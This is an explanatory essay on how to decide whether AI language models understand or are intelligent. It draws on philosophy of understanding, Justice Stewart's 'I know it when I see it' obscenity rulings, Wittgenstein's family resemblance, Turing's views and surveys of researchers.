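# Criteria for attributing understanding or intelligence to AI systems, and the "I know it when I see it" problem

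## What is being asked when a machine is said to understand

Since the first digital computers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether a machine could be intelligent or understand anything. Today the argument is mostly about language models. A language model is a neural network (a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People who deny that such a system is intelligent or understands usually point to a property, such as the material it runs on, the number of its neurons, the way its parts connect, or the ability to spend more computation on a harder question. Others name no property and say they know intelligence when they see it.

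Specialists also disagree. In a survey reported in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), 51% of 480 researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the results don't show what respondents thought of the models available that year. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided.

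More facts about AI models would only partly settle whether they understand or are intelligent. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) contrasts the views of two pioneers of neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton believes that today's models understand language as people do, while Yann LeCun has said that AI systems are not even as smart as a house cat. According to Nguyen, such disputes often depend more on what each side assumes understanding or intelligence requires than on what the systems do.

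### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

Intelligence is the capacity to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of situation, including new ones, though authors differ on the details. Nguyen points to a collection of some seventy definitions and, rather than add another, lists commonly acknowledged features, including learning, planning, reasoning, adaptability and efficiency with limited resources. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2023) defines intelligence roughly as the capacity for sophisticated goal-directed behaviour.

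Understanding is grasping how the parts of a subject relate to one another, so that one can explain, infer and handle new cases. It always has an object, such as engines, French or a friend. It requires more than knowing a collection of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) observes that someone can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing very little else about rain. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

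To be conscious is to have experience. Chalmers follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in saying that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Most people think there is something it is like to be a bat, but nothing it is like to be a water bottle.

Understanding, intelligence and consciousness do not always occur together. The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur gave his students a simple test of the ideas behind his course, and one student asked whether to answer the way he had taught her or the way she usually thought about such things. According to Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques*, two-thirds of the class thought about physics more as Aristotle had than as Newton did. The same students did well on textbook problems, for which they had, in Mazur's words, "a bag of tricks, formulas to apply". They were conscious and, by any ordinary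 standard, intelligent, but they did not understand the mechanics they were getting marks for. Chalmers notes that researchers broadly agree that cats and mice are conscious, yet nobody credits these animals with human-level intelligence.

Mazur's students show that a conscious, intelligent being can fail to understand. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could understand without being conscious. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) contrasts a notion of understanding based on outward performance with one that also requires subjective experience, and traces the second through a long line of work in AI. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues illustrate a reason some recent philosophers give for requiring experience. A person may accept that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, then understand the fact more deeply, or in a different way, after seeing a bowling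 ball beside a peppercorn. Perhaps a being that cannot consciously imagine anything would miss this further understanding.

The felt "aha!" is a weaker candidate for a requirement. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. This counts against requiring that feeling, but not against requiring other kinds of experience. The cognitive scientist Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, recommends separating the question of understanding from that of sentience on practical grounds, because a definition that requires sentience makes language understanding impossible to test scientifically.

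In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth contends that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If he is right, computers probably lack experience. To conclude that they also lack understanding, one must assume that whatever understands is conscious, and that assumption needs its own argument.

### What understanding might consist in

Most philosophical accounts start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, but they disagree about what grasping is. Some treat it as a kind of knowledge, typically of causes or explanations, that requires no abilities beyond those involved in ordinary knowledge. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, replies that a person can possess a correct explanation without grasping it, and takes grasping a property to be roughly the ability to recognise instances of it. Others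 treat abilities as central. Alison Hills, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, speaks of "cognitive control". Someone who has merely heard that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy may accept this but lack the control needed to draw further conclusions from the link between the two claims. Cognitive scientists usually explain understanding in terms of an inner model. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on concepts and compact mental models of cause and effect, which let people predict, generalise and ask what would have happened otherwise.

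Chen and colleagues divide accounts of machine understanding into two main kinds. Model-based accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation that mirrors the structure of the subject. Ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Either kind can also require experience, or a history in which the system's word for strawberries, for example, traces back to actual strawberries, directly or through other people. This history requirement overlaps with the demand for "grounding", a connection between symbols and the world through perception and action. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued for grounding with the example of a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads to further entries. John Searle raised a related worry with his Chinese Room, in which a man answers messages in Chinese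 by following rules for symbols he cannot read.

### Criteria that define and criteria that indicate

A property proposed as a test of understanding may be a constitutive criterion, meaning that it is part of what understanding is, or an evidential criterion, meaning that it is a sign of understanding but can mislead. For example, tuberculosis is infection with a particular bacterium, so the infection is a constitutive criterion for the disease. A lasting cough is only an evidential criterion, because it can have other causes.

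Chen and colleagues show why the difference matters with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, stores a table of measured falls and reads off the answer. The second, EQUATION, computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. EQUATION scores 76% on a test and LOOK-UP 83%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Two scientists who agree on every fact about the programs can still disagree about which one understands falling objects better. A scientist who thinks understanding consists in test performance will choose LOOK-UP. A colleague who treats performance only as evidence, and cares about how the program reaches its answer, will choose EQUATION, since it contains the relation between time and distance and the table does not.

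The first scientist does not have to keep that verdict, because EQUATION can give an answer for a time that is missing from the table and LOOK-UP cannot. Someone who identifies understanding with an ability can therefore favor EQUATION too, provided that the ability covers cases beyond the original test. The open question is then how far beyond the test the ability must extend.

Real tests have misled people in much the same way. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose which statement fitted the argument, either that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as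 "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than guessing, so its high score had not shown that it grasped the arguments.

A second distinction concerns how closely a property is tied to understanding. A necessary condition must be met for something to be the case, and a sufficient condition is enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary for human life. They are not sufficient, since a place can have both and no people. Under the traditional definition, being born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church, is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. An evidential criterion may be neither. A cough is evidence of tuberculosis, for example, but some people with the disease have no cough.

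### The form of the denial

Chalmers asks anyone who denies that language models are conscious to name a feature X such that the models lack X and a system that lacks X probably isn't conscious, and to give good reasons for both claims. Most denials of understanding fit the same mould. In a strict version, with P for the property:

1. Everything that understands has P.
2. This system lacks P.
3. So this system does not understand.

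The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. An opponent has to attack a premise, either by showing that the system has P or by refuting the first line with a single clear case of understanding without P. For example, if P is the ability to speak aloud, a man who has lost his voice to surgery but still reads, writes and teaches law refutes the first line, because he understands the law without P.

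A clear case of the opposite kind, something that has P but does not understand, shows that P is not sufficient for understanding. A railway station loudspeaker plays announcements in perfectly good speech but understands nothing about trains, so we cannot infer that something understands from the fact that it talks. This example does not show that speech is unnecessary for understanding. In disputes about AI, people often confuse the two claims and present something that has P but does not understand as if it refuted the requirement for P.

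Chalmers's wording includes "probably", which makes the argument harder to refute but also weaker. One exception does not refute a claim about what is usually true, but the person making the claim must still say how often P and understanding occur together, and why the pattern should hold for a system unlike those in which people observed it. Before there were computers, every being that people credited with understanding had parents, yet hardly anyone would conclude that a system on a silicon chip lacks understanding because it has no parents. A regularity among known cases can rule out a new kind of case only with some account of what P contributes to understanding. If P is meant to be constitutive of understanding, the claim covers every possible case, so a coherent imaginary example can count against it.

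Both sorts of counterexample depend on cases that are clear without appeal to P. A defender of P who replies that the voiceless lawyer cannot really understand, because he cannot speak, has assumed the point in dispute. Trott describes a related problem with ruling models out in advance, a position he calls "axiomatic rejection". If a language model cannot understand by definition, then any comprehension test on which it matches people must be a bad test, and researchers would have to discard many of the tests now used to measure human understanding. He also asks critics who rely on a missing property to say exactly what would count as having it, since otherwise they can change the requirement whenever a system meets it.

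### How a language model produces a token

Several of the proposed properties concern how a model produces an answer. The first step is to cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common method that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. As "h" suggests, a token need not mean anything by itself.

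The network next exchanges each number for a vector, a long list of numbers that one can think of as encoding what the token might mean. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which does two things. An operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Then the vector goes through layers of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

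output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The weights and constants are among the network's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Since every unit has a weight for each of its inputs, a network has far more parameters than units.

After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "salt and". If "pepper" scores 4, "vinegar" 2 and "computer" 0, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats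 the process on the longer text.

One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one new token. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many sequential steps a single pass can carry out. Many recent models therefore produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Each token is added to the input, so later passes can build on earlier output. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that this improves performance on logic and relational reasoning tasks.

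Training sets the parameters by repeatedly adjusting them to make the actual next token in the training text more probable. Further rounds teach the model to follow instructions and to prefer the kinds of answer that human raters liked. Many current models also handle images and sound, which are converted into tokens in the same way. Engineers specify every calculation in this process, but they cannot tell from this what procedure the finished parameters carry out when a model solves a problem, so researchers have to look for it inside the trained network.

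### Neurons, synapses, cortex and cerebellum

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse along its own fibre. Signals pass between neurons at junctions called synapses. One neuron can have thousands of synapses, and their strengths change as an animal learns. The two regions of the human brain that matter most for arguments about intelligence are the cortex and the cerebellum. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the two large hemispheres, and perception, language and planning depend heavily on it. The cerebellum is a smaller, densely packed structure beneath the hemispheres, at the back of the head, and contains most of the brain's neurons. It is best known for coordinating and timing movement, but it also contributes to thought and language.

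Researchers took the vocabulary of artificial networks from this anatomy, but the match is loose. A unit corresponds roughly to a neuron, but it produces a single number, whereas a neuron sends pulses whose timing matters and responds to a changing chemical environment. A parameter corresponds roughly to the strength of one synapse, so comparing a model's billions of parameters with the number of neurons in a brain means comparing something like connections with cells.

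## Recognising intelligence without a definition

The phrase "I know it when I see it," which some people apply to intelligence, became famous through an American court case about a French film. Over the following decade, judges found that it had weaknesses as a standard.

### Stewart's phrase in the courts

Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, was convicted of obscenity for showing *The Lovers*, Louis Malle's film about an unhappy marriage. The state's courts upheld his conviction, but the Supreme Court overturned it in 1964. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Jacobellis v. Ohio (1964)*, six justices found that the film was not obscene, but they wrote four opinions, none supported by more than two of them.

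In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, Justice Potter Stewart concluded that the Constitution lets criminal obscenity law reach only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the term and doubted he could ever "succeed in intelligibly doing so". "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and the film in this case "is not that". In its best-known use, then, the phrase expressed Stewart's certainty that a film fell outside a category whose limits he couldn't state.

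Two years later, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ginzburg v. United States*, Stewart called the class "distinct and easily identifiable" and this time described it, borrowing from a government brief. The description covered, among other things, photographs and films that graphically show sexual acts with "no pretense of artistic value". Stewart could say a good deal about what he was recognising once he tried, but his list of typical cases did not define the class.

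The other justices had their own tests, and for years no majority could agree on one. From 1967 the Court reversed a conviction whenever at least five justices, each applying his own test, thought the material was not obscene. It decided at least 31 cases this way, usually without giving reasons. Several justices and most of the clerks watched the films together at the Court. In the dark, clerks would call out "I know it when I see it", according to a passage from Bob Woodward and Scott Armstrong's book *The Brethren* quoted on *Regulation of Obscenity*, a teaching page from the UMKC law school in Kansas City.

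Five U.S. Supreme Court justices finally agreed on a written test in *Miller v. California* (1973). Material is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that as a whole it appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex, if it shows in a patently offensive way sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, and if as a whole it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Justice William Brennan thought even this too vague. In his dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, decided the same day, he wrote that the justices had assumed they knew obscenity when they saw it but were "manifestly unable to describe it in advance" clearly enough to separate it from protected speech. Nobody, he argued, could be certain that a film was obscene until five justices had pronounced it so. Stewart, who later lamented that "I know it when I see it"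 might end up on his gravestone, joined that dissent.

Brennan's main complaint was that people had no fair warning of what would count as a crime. That matters less in a dispute about AI, where calling a system unintelligent carries no criminal penalty. He also complained that verdicts varied with the outlook and idiosyncrasies of whoever was judging, and that a court that gave no reasons seemed to be acting arbitrarily. Those complaints do apply to judgments about AI. Still, he did not show that Stewart had misjudged any particular film. The legal scholar Oldfather places Stewart among judges who think the law may properly use concepts nobody can fully put into words. People rely on such concepts outside the law too, often with good reason.

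### Concepts whose members share no single feature

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known argument that people can use a word properly without a definition. He asked what board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests have in common. *Family Games* (Sandis, 2021) quotes his advice to "look and see" rather than insist that there must be something. Chess and football have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Patience, a card game for one, has no opponent. Overlapping similarities connect games, like those of build, eye colour and gait among members of a family, and Wittgenstein called them family resemblances.

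McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, thinks the idea of family resemblance is misconceived and best dropped, though he does not dispute that games may lack a common feature. One familiar difficulty is that anything resembles anything else in some way. A coronation and a chess match both have a king, strict rules and long silences, but a coronation is not a game. Someone who appeals to resemblance therefore has to say which similarities count and how many are enough.

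A cluster concept makes this explicit. It comes with a list of features, none of them necessary, and a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. If some features matter more than others, each can have a weight, and the rule becomes:

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ ≥ t

Here each f is 1 if the thing has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the feature's weight, and t is the threshold. Suppose the list for intelligence is learning, planning, reasoning, adaptability and efficiency, each with a weight of 1, and the threshold is 4. Five systems that each lack a different feature would all count as intelligent, even though no feature on the list is common to all five.

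People already judge one another somewhat like this. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories learns very little, but if he still reasons well and plays a strong game of chess, nobody calls him unintelligent. If intelligence is a cluster concept, no single listed property is required for it, so lacking one doesn't show that a model is unintelligent. A critic can still argue that the model lacks too many of the properties, but she has to say which ones so that others can check. People who rely on family resemblance instead of a definition still have to point to similarities and differences.

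### Faces, sentences and mushrooms

People can also recognise things without being able to list the features they rely on. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. Fluent English speakers hear "a lovely old green coat" as right and "a green old lovely coat" as wrong, but few can state the rule for ordering the adjectives. Those who can't still know which phrase is right. Someone who claims to recognise intelligence can say that this is the same kind of skill.

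But we have grounds for trusting these skills. Someone who waves at a friend soon learns whether they recognised the right person, and has had such feedback thousands of times. In grammar, what is correct depends largely on how speakers talk, so lasting agreement among them counts for more than a rule in a book. Even there, first impressions can mislead, and reasoning can correct them. "More people have been to Berlin than I have" sounds fine until one asks what it means. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" sounds like gibberish, but it follows the ordinary rules and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died.

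People have had plenty of practice judging intelligence in other people, and they get feedback, such as when they find out whether a new colleague who interviewed well can do the job. The judgment they develop relies on how abilities go together in humans. Someone who writes a clear essay on contract law can usually also answer simple questions about a contract, and someone who makes a childish mistake in arithmetic is usually bad at harder mathematics. A language model may have one of these abilities without the other, so people may overrate it after a fluent essay or underrate it after a silly mistake. Similarly, immigrants from South-East Asia have poisoned themselves in North America by eating death caps, which resemble an edible mushroom they could reliably identify at home.

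### Turing and the observer's state of mind

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the computing pioneer Alan Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on its properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, or see little plan behind it, he thought we are not much tempted to consider it intelligent. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, also cites his remark that one man may consider an object intelligent and another may not.

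Turing described a chess experiment and had tried a version of it. A player faces two opponents, a person and a "paper machine", which is someone mechanically following written rules for choosing moves. Turing reported that the player may find it hard to tell which is which. A second player who had read the rules could predict the machine's moves and would be less impressed by the same game.

As a remark about psychology, this is plausible and leaves open what intelligence is. Proudfoot thinks that Turing meant more. On her reading he treated intelligence as response-dependent, which means that how observers respond to a thing helps to settle whether it is intelligent. Many philosophers think of colour in this way. To be red, on their view, is to look red to people with normal sight in normal light. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, gives the general form:

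x is F if and only if observers O judge x to be F in conditions C.

The claim is meant to be a priori, so that anyone who has the concept could work out that it is true without experiments. In Proudfoot's version for Turing, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game, in which the interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden computer and a hidden person. A computer that fails might still be intelligent. Whether this is a good account depends on the choice of observers and conditions, and on whether the observers could all be mistaken.

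Turing's average interrogator is someone who is not an expert on machines. In a radio debate in 1952 he explained that once people can see cause and effect working in a brain, they regard the process as "unimaginative donkey work" and stop calling it thinking. He may well be right about people, but excluding experts needs a better justification. We leave colour-blind people out of the account of red because they can't tell apart things that others can, whereas an engineer who examines a program can tell apart *more* than the average person can. She could tell EQUATION from LOOK-UP, for example, by reading their code. Wheeler objects that if the average interrogator's response settles the matter, an expert who disagrees is wrong simply because she disagrees with a novice. Choosing whoever is good at detecting intelligence as the observers wouldn't help either, because the formula would then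 be true but empty. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this a "whatever-it-takes" formulation.

What the average observer counts as intelligent also changes over time. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, is confident that serious people in 1960, given a current model to play with, would have said that it could think and understood its words. Many people today are much warier of saying so. Masley's claim about 1960 is a guess, but if it is correct and average observers settle the question, the same model would be intelligent by the standard of 1960 and might not be by today's. A defender of this standard could use only observers from one period, but would then need a reason to prefer that period's opinion.

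The choice of test conditions raises a similar problem. Proudfoot's conditions include a hidden machine, free choice of topic and a human competitor, and each has a purpose. Wheeler notes, for instance, that judges who meet contestants one at a time often mistake people for machines, apparently because they are anxious not to be fooled. The restriction to the actual world rules out imaginary machines that answer from impossibly large tables. But why test a machine through conversation rather than a month of working together on a difficult project? If the reason is that one setting reveals intelligence better, then the judges are detecting intelligence, and their response isn't what makes the machine intelligent.

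Wheeler distinguishes two forms of response-dependence by what they imply about error. In the transparency model, being intelligent is just seeming intelligent to the right observers in the right conditions, so these observers can't be wrong. Obscenity before 1973 was close to this in practice, because the votes of five justices settled what was obscene. In the reference-fixing model, responses only pick out what we are talking about. People first identified water as the colourless, tasteless liquid that feels wet, and chemists later found that it was H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different make-up would not be water, even if it fooled everybody.

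Proudfoot thinks it anachronistic to ask whether Turing meant the concept of intelligence or the property. Wheeler argues that she is committed to transparency and that Turing's remarks fit reference-fixing better. He adds that transparency may be circular, since it explains intelligence through judgements that take intelligence to make. Redness doesn't raise this problem, because a person needn't be red to have a sensation of red. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, uses Turing's remarks to object to computationalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for a mind. Wheeler, however, thinks that a particular kind of computation could turn out to be the underlying nature of intelligence, just as H₂O is the underlying nature of water.

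Reference-fixing is the more plausible account, because it allows for every observer being wrong. But it makes recognition an evidential criterion. An observer's impression is a reason to think that a system has whatever intelligence turns out to be, and examining how the system works could overrule that impression. The account also assumes that intelligence has a single underlying nature. Jewellers used "jade" for centuries before chemists discovered that it covered two different minerals, and "intelligence" may also cover more than one thing.

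### Four conditions for trusting recognition

Recognition is worth treating as evidence of intelligence when it seems to respond to something in the thing being judged. Judges should agree with each other, their verdict should stay the same over time and when they aren't told what they are judging, and it should be possible for that verdict to be wrong.

*Judges agree.* They have to reach their verdicts separately and agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose two judges each call 90% of the systems they see unintelligent. If they gave those verdicts at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance agreement, is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. If the judges agree in 91% of cases, κ is only 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect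 agreement. Each judge's verdict must also be able to depend on the case. Six justices voted for Jacobellis, but two of them, Hugo Black and William Douglas, believed that the government could not ban any film for obscenity, so their votes were no evidence of whether *The Lovers* was obscene. Similarly, someone who would deny understanding to any computer, whatever it did, provides no evidence about a particular model.

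*The judgement stays the same when the system's identity is hidden.* If a reader finds an essay thoughtful until she learns that a language model wrote it, she is responding to the label at least as much as to the essay. Origin can be relevant. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of where it came from, and some philosophers hold that understanding also depends on a system's history or on what it is made of. But a person who judges on that basis is using a criterion rather than recognition alone, and should state and defend it.

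A judge should give the same performance the same verdict next year unless they have learned something relevant about the system. The discovery that BERT had done well on a test of arguments by relying on words such as "not" was a good reason to think less of its score. Learning only that a machine follows some procedure isn't a good reason to think less of its performance. If a neuroscientist could explain and predict everything that happens in a mathematician's brain, the mathematician would still be intelligent. An explanation counts against intelligence only if it shows that something is missing, such as any grasp of the arguments in BERT's case.

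*The judgement can be wrong.* There must be some possible discovery that would lead the judge to say "I was mistaken", as when the woman I took for my sister turns round and is a stranger. The courts also came to accept that a jury could apply its community's standards and still get the answer wrong. In 1974, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed a Georgia court's decision to uphold an obscenity conviction for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge*.

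A judgement can meet all four conditions and still be false. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. Nearly everyone sees the line with inward-pointing heads as longer. People agree about this, need no label to see it, and go on seeing it for years, but measuring the lines shows that they are wrong. A judgement that meets the conditions therefore counts as evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out how far people's judgements of AI meet the conditions.

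### Using the phrase to deny

Suppose Marta and Owen give a language model a rental contract neither of them has seen before. The model points out that clause 4 lets the tenant sublet the flat, but clause 19 ends the lease if anyone else moves in. It explains how the tenant could lose her home by relying on clause 4. Marta says the model obviously understands the contract. Owen disagrees, and says he knows understanding when he sees it.

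Marta asks what a better answer would have included. Owen says the answer is fine and needed nothing more. She asks whether he would say the same about a trainee who had written it. He says no, because a trainee would understand. She offers to try a harder contract. Owen says the model will probably do well on that one too, but still won't understand it.

Owen has given Marta a conclusion without premises, so she has nothing to dispute. He names no property that she could show the model to have, and no answer from the model, or any other discovery, would prove him wrong. The model's answers therefore cannot support his conclusion either. His verdict on the same text depends on who he imagines wrote it. If Marta replied that she too knows understanding when she sees it, and that she sees it here, her conclusion would have the same support as his.

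Unlike Owen, Stewart made his denial while deciding a court case. The justices' vote ended the case whether or not their reasons were good, and the denial spared a man punishment. A dispute about understanding has no final vote, and no similar reason to lean towards "no" when in doubt.

Owen's denial would do more harm if he drew conclusions from it. Masley observes that people who say AI can't "really think" often infer that it will never discover anything new, or that it can't plan and so may not be especially dangerous. Owen's denial would not justify a similar prediction that the model will be useless on unfamiliar kinds of contract, because he has not identified any ability it lacks and has already granted that it will probably do well on a harder contract.

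Owen could restart the argument by making a prediction. He might say the model is only repeating standard warnings to tenants and would give the same warning if clause 19 allowed subtenants. Marta can test this by changing the clause. If the model drops the warning and correctly explains why, Owen has to give up this objection. If it repeats the warning, Marta has a reason to doubt what she thought she saw.

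## How people judge in practice, and how their standards move

Researchers agree more about what intelligence requires than about whether AI systems have it. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that 303 researchers completed between November 2024 and January 2025. They worked in fields such as language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience. Most were academics, and most worked in Europe or North America. From ten criteria that recur in published definitions of intelligence, respondents marked the ones relevant to their own use of the word, and then the ones they thought current systems based on language models lacked.

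| Criterion | Meaning given in the survey | Relevant | Lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | making sense of new environments or tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | logical inference | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
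| Planning | anticipating events and organising actions | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | extracting useful information from the environment and acting on it | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | accomplishing defined objectives | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | being embedded in a physical or virtual environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

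Field, occupation and career stage made almost no difference to which criteria people chose, but respondents disagreed much more about whether current systems were intelligent. Only 29% agreed that they were, with agreement at about 56% among students, 48% among postdocs and 23% among senior researchers. About 45% of the cognitive scientists agreed, against 14% of the computational linguists. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent technology were also more likely to say that it already existed. Their goal may have influenced their judgement, or people who think such technology is possible may be more likely to work on it.

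Højer and colleagues see significant agreement in the 71% of respondents who did not call the systems intelligent, but this is weak agreement between judges. Two respondents picked at random would give the same verdict about 59% of the time (0.71 × 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.29), compared with 50% if they tossed coins. They would agree 76% of the time on whether generalisation is relevant to intelligence.

Embodiment was the only criterion that more respondents called lacking than relevant. Even people who think a body has nothing to do with intelligence can see that ChatGPT has none. Yet 47% left the box unticked, perhaps because they skipped criteria they didn't care about. Whatever the reason, an unticked box did not always mean that the respondent thought the system had the property. This also applies to understanding, which the survey listed without a definition. At most 36% said that current systems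 lacked it, which Højer and colleagues contrast with the nearly even split among language researchers in 2022, but we can't infer that the rest thought the systems understood.

### Ants, language models and amoebas

Højer and colleagues also gave respondents a list of living things and artificial systems and asked which were intelligent. Nearly everyone chose humans. Every living thing on the list except the amoeba got more votes than any artificial system, and language models came between ants and amoebas. The ranking is based on the number of votes, so it does not mean that the average respondent thought an ant was cleverer than ChatGPT.

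Even so, the ranking is hard to reconcile with the criteria that respondents had just chosen. 83% had said that logical inference was relevant, and a 2024 language model could draw conclusions from a rental contract, which an ant cannot do. Someone who cares most about adaptability might still reasonably favour ants, because they navigate well and cope with rough, changing ground. A living body is the most obvious thing that ants have and language models lack, but only 23% had called embodiment relevant. Agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps with some independence, got slightly fewer votes than ordinary language models, although planning and achieving goals were both on the list of criteria.

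Some respondents may have relied on a criterion not among the ten. Of the 35 who described additional criteria, several mentioned self-awareness, consciousness or being alive. Others may have meant "intelligent for an insect" when they voted for ants, but held language models to a human standard. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may use the word differently for different things. Under either explanation, the criteria people list do not reliably predict how they apply the word. Respondents also saw only the word "ant" or the name of a kind of system, and no behaviour, so the survey could not show whether they would recognise intelligence without a label.

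The answers also predate the models of late 2025 and 2026. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that only three years after OpenAI described its models as good at grade-school mathematics, it announced that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. This problem, about the equations that govern fluid flow, had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s. A researcher who said in December 2024 that language models couldn't reason was judging much weaker systems, so the 59% in the table can't be applied to today's models. If she has since changed her mind, her judgement isn't unstable, because the performance she is judging has changed too.

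About 60% of respondents also rejected the statement that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent. Those who still hold this view need to say what today's systems lack, and they can no longer cite an inability to do hard mathematics.

### Five scientists and one word

In September 2026 the magazine Undark published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts on whether AI could ever match human intelligence. Antipov's *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (2026) ("Is AI Intelligent at All?") summarised them in Russian that November. The linguist Emily Bender was the most sceptical. She saw no convincing signs of real thought in current systems, and said that skill with words does not prove a grasp of their meaning. The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar defined intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to one's surroundings. Current systems do both, so she saw no reason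 to deny them some intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that there is any single ability called intelligence. Small children, for example, spend hours dropping things and opening boxes just to see what happens, and such exploration can conflict with reaching a particular goal quickly.

Another computer scientist, Melanie Mitchell, suggested a practical test. ChatGPT can explain how to repair a dishwasher and tell the owner to press the red button to the left of the door. If there are two red buttons, a person will look at the machine and probably work out which one was meant. Mitchell doubted that the model could apply its own advice in such an unfamiliar setting. Unlike a general denial of intelligence, her doubt can be tested by giving a model a camera and a dishwasher with two red buttons.

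Some of the disagreement comes from talking about different machines. Anandkumar's main example was a weather model she helped develop, which runs tens of thousands of times faster than traditional methods. Bender was talking about chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she complains that people use the term for protein-folding programs, chess engines, translation software and much else without defining it precisely. Bender could be right that chatbots don't grasp meaning even if Anandkumar is right that a weather model learns and adapts. Even if the model's forecasts improved, they would still disagree about whether learning and adapting are enough for intelligence.

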